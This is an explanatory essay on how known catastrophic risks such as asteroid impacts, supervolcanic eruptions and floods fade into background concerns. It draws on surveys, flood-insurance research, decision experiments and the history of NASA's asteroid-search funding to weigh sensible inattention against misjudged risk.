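# How known catastrophic risks become background concerns, and what that means for priorities

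## What it means for a risk to become a background concern

An asteroid about 10 km across hit Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs. Most adults have heard the story and know, if they stop to think, that it could happen again. Hardly anyone considers this risk when choosing where to live, how much to save or whom to vote for, although people lock their doors and insure their cars against far smaller harms.

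A background concern is a risk that people acknowledge when asked but that seldom changes their choices, votes or spending. The hazard is publicly known, and few people deny it. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023), a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 US adults, found that 60% thought watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, the US space agency, and another 30% called it important but less pressing. It ranked first among nine objectives, far ahead of sending astronauts to the moon (12%) or to Mars (11%). But respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, because they were weighing asteroids against other things NASA might do, not against hospitals or lower taxes. A third of them had heard nothing about NASA in the past year.

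### Worry, behaviour and spending

Concern about a risk can fade from people's feelings, their private behavior, and government spending and legislation. It can fade from one without fading from the others, and treating one as a measure of the others causes much confusion.

Worry is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about possible causes of human extinction, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 37% about an asteroid. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reported a later YouGov poll in which 46% thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years. If those people acted on that belief, many would probably leave the large cities, but nobody has reported an exodus.

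*Dreaming of the end of the world*, a 2024 ethics blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, discusses a similar gap between what people say they believe and how they act. In May 2012, Ipsos found that one in seven people worldwide believed the end of the world was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar resets. The post argues that they did not really believe it, because few of them seemed to lose sleep, visit their relatives or take out loans they would never have to repay. But nobody measured this behaviour, and people with a weak belief would act the same way as people with none. The example is still a good reason not to infer behaviour from survey answers.

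Some evidence suggests that professed belief in catastrophe is not always idle. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, reported in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, which questioned 1,409 people after a series of pilot studies. About one American in three expects the world to end within their lifetime. The end feels distant and abstract to the majority, but people who thought it was close rated global risks as more severe, feared them more and were readier to support costly action against them. Those who left the end in God's hands were less willing to pay for prevention. However, the study measured attitudes and did not test whether people acted on them.

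People can also keep protecting themselves after they stop worrying. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, observes in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people now wear seat belts mainly out of habit and social pressure, not because they think about the odds of a crash. Public spending can likewise continue without much fear. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, even though asteroids worry Americans less than nuclear weapons or pandemics do. Whether worry falls or persists is therefore weak evidence of whether a society is protecting itself.

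### Expected loss

To ask whether people give a risk too little attention, one needs some measure of how large it is. The usual one is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do:

expected loss = probability × harm

Take the 10 km asteroid. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, puts the chance of such an impact at about one in a hundred million in any given year. Suppose that it would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Then

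8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80 expected deaths a year.

Almost every year has no deaths from this cause, and about one year in a hundred million has 8 billion, so no year will ever have 80. The figure of 80 is an average over a period far longer than humans have existed, which is one reason it makes so little impression on people.

The sum also uses only the long-run rate of impacts and leaves out what astronomers have since learned about where the large objects are. Estimates for asteroids of all sizes show how much that knowledge can matter. The first quantitative assessment, published by Clark Chapman and David Morrison in 1994, put expected deaths at a few thousand a year, even though there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Boslough suggests that sky surveys may since have brought the estimate down to about 100. Rare, enormous impacts account for most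 of the total in both estimates. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, therefore warn against relying on an average, which can obscure the possibility of a global disaster behind the much more frequent local ones.

Expected loss puts different hazards on one scale, but people do not respond to hazards according to it. Sandman imagines one hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country, and another with a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 some time in the next decade. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but the public will probably tolerate the first and certainly not the second. On this account, catastrophes should attract attention more easily than scattered deaths, which makes it more surprising that the largest ones so often fail to get it.

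The calculation is also only as reliable as the probability used in it. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published a report that took a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. *The Atlantic* then told its readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. But the Stern Review had assumed the 0.1% for a modelling exercise, not estimated it, as Sandman recounts, and the group published a correction. With today's population, a 0.1% annual chance would mean 8 million expected deaths a year, a hundred thousand times the asteroid figure.

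### Remote each year, likely in the long run

A yearly probability can mislead in its own way, because exposure to most hazards lasts much longer than a year. If an event has probability *p* in each year, and the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When the result is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, so doubling the period roughly doubles the chance. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on rare and costly events, describes a factory that will stand for 25 years in an earthquake zone. A chance of 1 in 100 each year comes to about 1 in 5 over the 25 years (22% by the formula). Managers who hear "1 in 5" are far more likely to take the danger seriously than managers who hear "1 in 100", although the risk is the same.

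Giant volcanic eruptions show the effect on a larger scale. In *Risk of volcano catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts*, a University of Birmingham press release about a *Nature* article, Lara Mani and Mike Cassidy cite ice-core evidence that an eruption ten to a hundred times larger than the one in Tonga in January 2022 happens about once every 625 years. The chance in any one year is 0.16%, which is easy to dismiss. The formula gives about 15% over a century, close to the one in six that Mani quotes, and about 11% over 71 years, the current world average lifetime.

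Even over the same 71 years, the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth is less than one in a million. Smaller asteroids are more likely to hit. Nugent and colleagues estimate that the probability of an impact by an asteroid at least 140 m across is about 0.009% a year, or roughly 1 in 155 over a lifetime, which is higher than the chance that lightning will strike a given person. Their estimate is based on three hits among five million simulated asteroids, and other recent calculations give less than half that probability. The lightning comparison also compares an impact anywhere on the planet with an accident to one person, and some of these asteroids would come down over the ocean and kill nobody.

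The formula also assumes that the yearly probability stays fixed. This is reasonable for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, but much less so for nuclear war, where the danger in any year depends on who governs, what weapons they have and which countries they are in dispute with.

### Disasters that leave survivors, and those that do not

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, the usual starting point, includes any event that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential.

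A catastrophe, however large, is existential only if its damage is permanent. The 1815 eruption in Indonesia killed an estimated 100,000 people nearby and cooled the world by about a degree. Harvests failed, leading to famine, epidemics and violent uprisings, but the survivors rebuilt. A pandemic that killed one person in ten today would cause 800 million deaths, more than any war in history, but it would not be existential if the rest of humanity recovered.

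Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish global catastrophes from human extinction. The Global Priorities Project's report counted any event that killed at least a tenth of the world's population, while the headline in *The Atlantic* was about human extinction. According to Sandman, only two events in history, both pandemics, have killed that large a share of the population. Human extinction has no precedent, and treating the two categories as one makes it seem to have one.

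The expected loss of 80 deaths a year counts only people now alive. By that measure, losing all 8 billion is only slightly worse than losing 7.9 billion. Anyone who cares whether there are later generations will think it much worse, since 100 million survivors might repopulate the world.

Scholars dispute the definition of existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that under Bostrom's scheme genocide is by definition not an existential risk, and mass suffering that leaves survivors falls into a less serious class. This objection is stronger against people who use the term to rank evils than against those who use it only to mark what is irreversible. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that philosophers have not settled what the concept means, and asks, among other things, whether it should refer to a loss of expected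 value or a loss of potential. For the cases that follow, it is enough to distinguish catastrophes that allow recovery from those that do not.

### Delegated and neglected risks

Most people do nothing about asteroids or giant eruptions, but ignoring asteroids is much more reasonable because NASA and its partners track them and test ways to deflect them. A risk is delegated when, as with asteroids, most people can ignore it because a standing body watches it and acts for them. It is neglected when most people ignore it although nobody is handling it adequately, as with giant eruptions.

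Mani and Cassidy count large eruptions among the neglected risks. An eruption of the size they describe would have climatic effects similar to those of a 1 km asteroid and is hundreds of times more likely, yet asteroid work receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year and volcano preparedness receives nothing comparable. *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, published in Eos, cites a $300 million asteroid mission that NASA launched in 2021. Researchers who call for money for their own subject deserve some scepticism, and the difference in budgets does not prove neglect, because a spacecraft can push an asteroid off course while nobody yet knows how to stop an eruption. The gaps in monitoring are stronger evidence of neglect. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, according to the University of Birmingham, and volcanologists have been asking for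 a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years.

Ordinary citizens can't easily tell whether a risk has been delegated or neglected, because that depends on budgets, instruments and authority that few people ever check. Someone who assumes that somebody must be dealing with it is right about asteroids and largely wrong about volcanic eruptions, but the evidence is the same in both cases, that nothing has happened lately. A delegated risk can also become neglected without anyone noticing, if the responsible body loses its funding or keeps watching without the power to act.

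### Good sense or bad judgement

One explanation of why known risks fade is that people don't have time to think about every danger and are right to be selective. Kunreuther and colleagues accept that the mental shortcuts that lead people to disregard rare events are often highly efficient for routine, low-stakes decisions. Worrying about an asteroid achieves nothing because, unlike with car crashes, hardly anyone can name a personal precaution against it. Some theorists go further and defend rules that let decision-makers disregard very small probabilities altogether.

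The rival explanation is that people misjudge the risks. They use the same shortcuts for large decisions as for small ones, even though an error in a large decision may be irreversible. Kunreuther and colleagues find that individuals and firms often treat a low probability of disaster as zero. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, adds that people assume hazards will be no worse than the worst they have experienced, instead of inferring from small hazards that larger ones are possible. Because humanity has never experienced extinction, he expects people to underestimate that risk in particular.

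Delegation alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Kunreuther and colleagues list handing a painful decision to an agent as a potentially dysfunctional response, and they doubt that governments are less prone to short-term thinking than the people who make them up.

Doing nothing about a hazard can be sensible or careless, so the evidence has to come from when people ignore it and when they respond. People who are sensibly saving their attention for other things should ignore a hazard most readily when it is remote and a competent body is monitoring it, and should take notice when a credible warning arrives. If people are misjudging the hazard, their concern should rise after each disaster and fade as they forget it, whether or not the danger has changed, and warnings should make little difference. Inaction may also be more reasonable for a citizen than for a government facing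 the same hazard, because a householder who cannot monitor a volcano loses little by forgetting about it, whereas a ministry could pay for seismometers.

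## Floods and laboratory gambles: how people treat rare losses

Floods are useful for studying how people respond to a known risk. In the United States, official maps show how likely a flood is in each neighbourhood, and the government sets the price of insurance and records every policy. Researchers can therefore see what people do about the risk and when they change their minds.

### Cheap insurance that few people bought

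Ordinary American home insurance does not cover floods. Private companies sold flood cover until heavy losses in the 1920s drove them out of the market. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which offered policies on existing homes at heavily subsidised prices. Few people bought them. By mid-1972 fewer than 3,000 of the country's 21,000 flood-prone communities had joined the programme, and fewer than 275,000 homeowners had a policy.

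Some of those homeowners could not buy a policy because their community had not joined the federal flood insurance program. Residents of Rapid City, South Dakota, could buy one after the city joined in April 1971. When a flood did $163 million of damage there fourteen months later, only 29 policies were in force.

To find out why, Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in 43 flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California for *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). About half were insured against the hazard. Over 60% of the uninsured did not know that they could buy a policy. Of the uninsured in flood areas who could name the most they would pay, 27% named a figure above the actual price. These findings conflict with standard economic theory, which predicts that homeowners will compare the premium with the damage they expect and buy if the price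 is low enough.

Hope of federal aid does not seem to explain the low sales either, since most homeowners expected none after a disaster. The best predictors of having insurance were thinking the hazard serious and knowing someone who had a policy. *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report on the same project, estimated that people with both characteristics were 55 percentage points more likely to be insured than people with neither. Income and education were much weaker predictors. The interviews can't establish cause, because people who have paid for insurance may call the hazard serious to justify the expense.

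Congress stopped relying on persuasion in 1973 and made flood insurance a condition of most new mortgages in high-risk areas. Residential policies passed one million by 1977, but voluntary demand stayed weak. A RAND Corporation study found that only 20% of homeowners in the most flood-prone areas bought insurance when it wasn't required (Insurance Journal, *Few Homeowners Buy Flood Insurance When Not Required, Study Says*, 2006). Dixon and Clancy, in *Why Houstonians didn't buy flood insurance*, estimated that 25 to 45% of the houses flooded by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cited estimates that more than two-thirds of exposed properties are uninsured.

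Going without flood insurance can be reasonable. Most policyholders pay 30 to 40% more than the damage the government expects them to suffer, because the premium also covers the cost of running the programme. Owners with little equity also have less to lose, since they can walk away from a ruined house and leave much of the loss to the lender. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* (2024) reports that these owners were less inclined to insure, and that purchases rose and fell with house prices during the American housing boom and bust. Some buyers clearly do pay attention to their own risk. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) found strong evidence of adverse selection, in which people whose homes are riskier than the official price reflects are the most likely to buy.

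### The year after the flood

Price and equity can explain why someone never buys flood insurance, but not why the same person buys it just after a flood. The programme does not change a household's premium after a flood, and one flood hardly affects the chance of another. If people were using the flood maps and the historical record, a new flood should make little difference to sales.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this with records of every federal flood insurance policy. His main analysis covered 1990 to 2007 and counties containing 93% of the US population. He compared the number of policies per person in a community before and after a flood, adjusting for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. After these adjustments, which communities flood in a given year is close to random, so the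 change in policies per person should reflect the flood itself.

The number of policies rose by 8% in the year of the flood and was 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its level before the flood. The same rise and fall followed when another flood came. These percentages are of existing policies, not households, so in a town where 20 homes in 100 had insurance, a 9% rise would bring the number to about 22. Most uninsured households therefore remained uninsured even after a local flood.

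People also reacted to floods they had only seen on television. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded one, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television market, the effect didn't depend on distance from the flood or on whether the flooded place had a similar history of flooding, even though a similar history would have made the flood more informative.

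The size of the jump suggests that people rely on a short record. Suppose a town has had five floods in fifty years, but none in the last five. A resident who uses the full record estimates the yearly chance of a flood at 10%, and a flood the following year raises that only to 12% (6 in 51). A resident who considers just the last five years starts at zero. The same flood raises that estimate to 20%, and five more dry years return it to zero.

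Gallagher simulated how homeowners' beliefs would change if they used all the floods since 1958. This could not reproduce the pattern of insurance purchases, but a model in which people give recent floods more weight could. He could not fully separate forgetting from population turnover, since newcomers may know only about floods since they arrived. Purchases did fall back faster in growing towns, as they would if turnover mattered, but they rose no more after a flood in counties with many new arrivals than in counties with few.

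Many Americans who buy flood insurance drop it within a few years. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed all new federal policies from 2001 to 2009. Of the 841,000 that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. Across the years they studied, half of new policies lapsed within two to four years. Americans typically stayed in the same home for five or six years, so moving house explains only some of the lapses.

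Even after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many people who bought flood insurance did not keep it. The total number of policies rose by 14% in 2006, compared with at most 4% in the other years. But only 48% of the policies that began in 2006 were still in force three years later, slightly fewer than the 53% for those that began in 2005.

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference in how long people kept their policies between high-risk areas, where many owners must have insurance, and other areas. Lenders check for a policy when they grant a mortgage but may not check that the owner renews it. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports longer retention in high-risk areas, so the evidence is mixed. Some households probably cancel because money is short, which is reasonable if they would otherwise go without health insurance or drive on bald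 tyres. But tight budgets do not explain why demand for flood insurance follows the last flood so closely.

### Insuring against the wrong losses

Homeowners differ in wealth, knowledge and exposure, and these influences are hard to separate in the field. Laboratory experiments can hold them constant. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues studied how people choose which risks to insure against. In one set of experiments, they asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. Most of the balls were red, and drawing a blue one meant a loss. The urns differed in the chance and size of the loss, but the expected loss and the price of insurance were the same for each.

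Economic theory makes a clear prediction here. People who dislike risk should be keenest to insure against the rare, large loss, because losing most of what one has does disproportionate harm. Take someone with $100,000 whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 in 90 chance of losing $90,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000. This person should pay up to

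100,000 × (1 − 0.9^(1/10)) ≈ $1,048

to insure against the smaller loss, and up to

100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/90)) ≈ $2,526

to insure against the larger one.

Instead, more participants bought insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The losses were in "points" with no stated value and nobody actually played the gamble, so the researchers also ran a more realistic game in which participants managed a farm. Theil later studied the effect of stating the probability in different ways and reported contrasting results.

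Kenneth Arrow, an economist who had helped build the standard theory of insurance, saw the same preference in health insurance. In his foreword to the 1978 book, he recalled trying to buy protection against enormous medical bills and finding that the policy paid at most $15,000 a year. Other customers wanted policies that covered small, frequent bills, and some bought extra insurance for the ones their main policy left out.

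Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so people would rather risk a large loss than accept the small, certain loss of a premium. The other is that people treat a risk as if it were zero when its probability is below a "threshold of concern." They would then not insure against it, however large the loss or cheap the policy, which would explain why subsidies did so little for flood insurance.

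People have different thresholds for ignoring a risk, and some have none. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid for insurance in an experimental market. When the chance of a loss was very small, many bid nothing while others bid several times the expected loss, so the average bid would have described hardly anyone. A moderate average in a survey about rare risks can likewise conceal one group that ignores the danger and another that is badly frightened.

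### When finding out costs too much

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, proposed a different reason for ignoring rare losses. In their model, people would make a sound choice if they knew the true probability, but finding it out takes time, money or effort. If they expect to gain too little to justify the search, they don't search, and they go without insurance.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is an even chance that her house is at serious risk of flooding. If it is, a one-year insurance policy would be worth $60 more to her than it costs. If it is not, she would do better without one. Finding out is therefore worth $30 to her on average. If studying flood maps and getting quotes would take time and effort she values at $50, she is right not to bother. A neighbour with the same doubts but a more valuable house might be right to look.

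Under the two accounts, people should respond differently when they are told the probability of a loss. If search costs are the obstacle, they should start buying good policies. If people ignore probabilities below a threshold, those whose threshold is higher than the stated figure will still do nothing. In the urn experiments, everyone knew the probabilities without having to search for them, and many still declined to insure against the rarest losses, which supports the threshold account. Outside the laboratory, however, most uninsured homeowners did not know they could buy a policy, and search costs explain that well.

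Both explanations may apply at once, since people seldom look up probabilities. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite an experiment on risky management decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for them. The difference still matters for policy. If the obstacle is the effort of searching, an insurer or a public agency can remove it by telling each household its risk and offering a quote. If people ignore probabilities below some threshold, the agency must also change how they see the number, or require them to buy insurance.

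The reason someone ignores a risk also matters for judging their behavior. Ignoring it is sensible if investigating it isn't worth the effort, but not if they know there is a 1% chance of a ruinous loss and treat that chance as zero.

### Learning from years without a disaster

Participants in the urn experiments were told exact probabilities, but people mostly learn about hazards by living with them. In a decision from experience, people choose based on outcomes they have seen rather than probabilities they have been told, and they tend to give rare events less weight.

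Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared decisions based on a description with decisions based on experience. They gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the outcomes and probabilities. The others could press two unmarked buttons on a screen as often as they liked, at no cost, to see what each paid before making one choice for real money. In one problem the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of the students who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons.

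Part of the explanation is that rare events often don't appear in small samples. An event with a 5% chance per draw has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never appearing in ten draws. The students typically drew about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button, and a loss with a 10% chance per draw has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. A family that lives for twenty years in a house with a 1% annual flood risk has an 82% chance of never being flooded there.

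The same arithmetic can also lead to overreaction. Among people who draw ten times, the 40% who see the 5% event see it in at least 10% of their draws, at least twice its true rate. If everyone judges by their own sample, most people will underestimate the risk and a minority will overestimate it. The group's average estimate will be correct, but hardly any individual estimate will be. A disaster in a town shifts many residents at once from underestimating the risk to overestimating it, which fits the rush to buy insurance after a flood.

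*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It confirmed that people choose differently when they learn from experience than when they learn from a description, and found that small samples were the largest cause. The difference remained when people's samples matched the true probabilities, so unrepresentative samples explain only part of it. Its size also depended on the options, particularly on whether one of them was safe.

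Homeowners interviewed in 1974 gave answers that fit this account. The longer people had lived on the coast or in earthquake country, the less likely they were to think the hazard serious. In towns along rivers, longer-term residents were more likely to think it serious. Many residents of these towns had suffered floods, so a longer stay may have meant more experience of the hazard.

An uneventful past can also weaken a warning. In *The Effect of Safe Experience on a Warning's Impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had people choose repeatedly between a safe option and one that usually paid better but carried a small chance of a large loss. Some were warned about the loss before they began, and others only after a run of choices without one. Those warned late took more risks afterwards than those warned at the start. Both groups received the same information, but those warned late had already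 formed a habit and had good results to weigh against the warning.

Some of that resistance may be reasonable. If a warning is vague, a long safe record is evidence that the danger is small, but a short safe record adds almost nothing to a warning that gives a reliable probability. When the annual risk of a flood is 1%, there is about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, so a resident who has had ten safe years has little reason to doubt the map. A warning should therefore work better when someone moves in than it would years later.

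### When people overreact

People sometimes take remote dangers very seriously. Kunreuther and colleagues noted that in the 1970s travellers readily bought flight insurance at airports, although it cost more than ordinary life insurance, while hardly anyone bought subsidised burglary insurance, though burglary was far more likely. Plane crashes got heavy publicity, and passengers at an airport were likely to be thinking about them.

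Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Probability had much less effect on what people would pay to avoid the shock than on what they would pay to avoid losing money.

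The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea central to his work on regulation. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he reported asking law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk, which he described plainly to some and in gruesome detail to others. A tenfold increase in the probability raised the amounts by far less than tenfold. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments respond to the same fears by adopting measures whose benefits the public exaggerates. They also describe a bias towards action, in which people want something done about a frightening risk whether or not it helps.

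Paying more than the expected loss can be reasonable. The person with $100,000 in the earlier example should pay two and a half times the expected loss to avoid near-ruin, and avoiding fear is also worth some money. The stronger evidence of probability neglect is that people's answers barely change when the probability changes enormously.

Vivid cases can also prompt sensible precautions. After Betty Ford, the president's wife, and Happy Rockefeller, the wife of the vice-president-designate, had surgery for breast cancer in 1974, calls to one New York screening clinic rose from 30 or 40 a day to as many as 400. Doctors had long known that early detection saved lives, but women sought screening in response to the publicity in a way they had not in response to statistics. In the following three months, hospitals in Nashville reported twice as many breast cancer diagnoses as in the same period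 a year earlier, and many of the cancers were at an early stage.

The same person can therefore neglect a rare hazard at one time and overreact to it at another. People tend to ignore a rare hazard when their own experience of it has been uneventful, or when they see it only as a small number that brings no image to mind. They tend to overreact when it has just happened, when the news shows it repeatedly, or when a description makes them imagine the pain. Neither reaction depends much on the probability, which explains how a community can buy too little flood insurance for ten years and then rush to buy it when the risk is no higher than before.

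The pattern is only a tendency. Some people in the experimental market bid high for insurance without any recent disaster, and most households in flooded towns did not buy a policy. The laboratory studies also involved small stakes, and they can't show how people would treat a catastrophe they have never experienced.

### A 1% risk, or a 26% risk over 30 years

If people ignore small probabilities, an obvious remedy is to state the same risk over a longer period, as with the factory in the earthquake zone. A 1% annual chance of a flood is about a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years, the length of many American mortgages.

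In their 1977 report, Kunreuther and colleagues recommended describing risk over 10 or 25 years. Kunreuther and Meyer gave similar advice more than forty years later in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events* (2020). They wrote that if the annual chance of a severe hurricane is 1 in 100, the chance over 25 years is "greater than" 1 in 4. The correct figure is 22%, and it takes 29 years to pass 1 in 4. Anyone who uses the longer period to persuade people should calculate the chance correctly, because an exaggerated figure gives people a reason to distrust later ones.

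Tests suggest that the method makes people see the risk as greater, though this may not lead them to buy insurance. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people who read the probability of a flood over a long period judged the danger greater than people who read the probability for a single year.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments, with real money at stake, in which people bought more insurance when they saw the probability of a loss over a longer period. The effect persisted when participants made repeated choices and saw round after round pass without a loss, although the researchers had suspected it would wear off. However, the longer the period, the less people responded to how large the probability was. Laboratory sessions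 also last only minutes or hours, whereas homeowners have to renew their insurance every year for decades.

Restating the risk over a longer period also doesn't work for the rarest hazards. A danger with a one in a million chance each year has only about a 0.003% chance of occurring in 30 years, which most people would still treat as zero. Protection against such hazards is more likely to depend on specialists whose job is to keep watching for them.

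## Asteroid impact: a risk handed to specialists

Individuals can do little about an asteroid impact, so they depend on astronomers to search the sky, calculate orbits and warn governments. This arrangement is recent. Before 1998 NASA had no sustained programme to look for asteroids that might hit Earth.

### From curiosity to programme

Astronomers made the case for a search in the early 1990s, after Congress asked NASA to study the problem. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, and an international team proposed "Spaceguard", a network of six 2.5-metre telescopes that would track asteroids at least 1 km across. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro argued that the impact of a 1.5 km asteroid would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They thought it was well worth finding out more, especially because the work was so cheap.

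Chapman and Morrison put numbers on the hazard in 1994. As Chapman later restated them in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, an asteroid larger than 1.5 km could threaten modern civilisation and perhaps kill a quarter of the world's people, and the chance of such an impact is about one in several hundred thousand a year. Suppose the chance is 1 in 500,000. A quarter of the 1994 population was about 1.4 billion, so

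1,400,000,000 × 1/500,000 = 2,800 expected deaths a year.

The early estimate of a few thousand deaths a year put asteroids in the same range as floods and earthquakes. At that rate, one person's chance of dying in an impact over 71 years would be about 1 in 28,000. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash.

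The estimate depends heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster, and nobody has seen one do so. Larger asteroids are rarer, so a higher threshold means a lower expected loss. Chapman (2003) used a 3 km asteroid as his example of an impact that could bring a new Dark Age in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*.

The atmosphere gives good protection against smaller objects. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) found virtually no risk of death from those with less than 10 megatons of energy, because few of them get through. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 had about half a megaton. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, but killed nobody.

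Astronomers therefore looked for the largest asteroids first. NASA began its survey in 1998, aiming to find 90% of those over 1 km within ten years. By August 2025 it had found 874 and estimated that 50 remained (NASA, *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025*, 2025), so the catalogue was about 95% complete.

The catalogue of smaller asteroids is much less complete. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of those at least 140 m across, which could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline. Its 2025 figures put the catalogue at 45% complete, with 11,373 of these asteroids found and about 14,000 still to find. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave a rounder figure of about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026).

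### Why the money came

Congress set the 2005 target without providing money to meet it. For five years the search received less than $4 million a year, less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, reports that spending then reached $20 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and more than $150 million in 2019.

Dreier argues that funding for the search grew because asteroids had become useful to other programmes. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to send astronauts to an asteroid. NASA needed to find a suitable one, and cited this in its budget requests as a reason to expand the search. The arguments for the search had not changed, and fear does not explain the growth either, since the White House had settled on the 2014 increase before the Chelyabinsk meteor arrived.

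Local interests also helped. Congress began paying for DART, a test of whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, before NASA formally asked for the money. Dreier thinks Congress did this because the Maryland laboratory managing DART had no other planetary mission to follow its current work. This is an inference from timing, and Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. Still, the budget history looks quite unlike flood insurance sales, which jump after each disaster and then decline.

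Most of the money now goes to NEO Surveyor, the first space telescope built specifically to find hazardous asteroids. Ground telescopes detect reflected sunlight, so they easily miss dark objects and cannot search close to the Sun. NEO Surveyor will instead detect the heat asteroids give off. It will operate 1.5 million km from Earth, behind a six-metre sunshade, for at least five years, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

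For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the telescope, and Congress raised the telescope's share to $300 million. Dreier (2026) calculated in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the following year's request would cut NASA's science budget by 46%. The telescope seems likely to avoid this cut, as AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that a congressional committee had approved $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule.

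NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor in September 2027 at the earliest. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. According to Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science, Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*, Amy Mainzer, the scientist who leads the mission, told Congress that it should reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years. That would be at least 15 years late.

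### How astronomers estimate the odds

Astronomers estimate impact risk in two ways. They estimate the rate at which asteroids of a given size hit Earth, and the chance that a particular asteroid will hit on a particular date.

The general rate is the number of asteroids of that size multiplied by the average chance that each will hit. Astronomers estimate the number from how often their telescopes pick up asteroids already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are already known, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. They estimate the average chance by simulating how often asteroids on similar orbits hit Earth. The estimate by Nugent and colleagues, 0.009% a year for all asteroids of at least 140 m combined, implies that each of the roughly 25,000 has, on average, about a 1 in 280 million chance of hitting each year.

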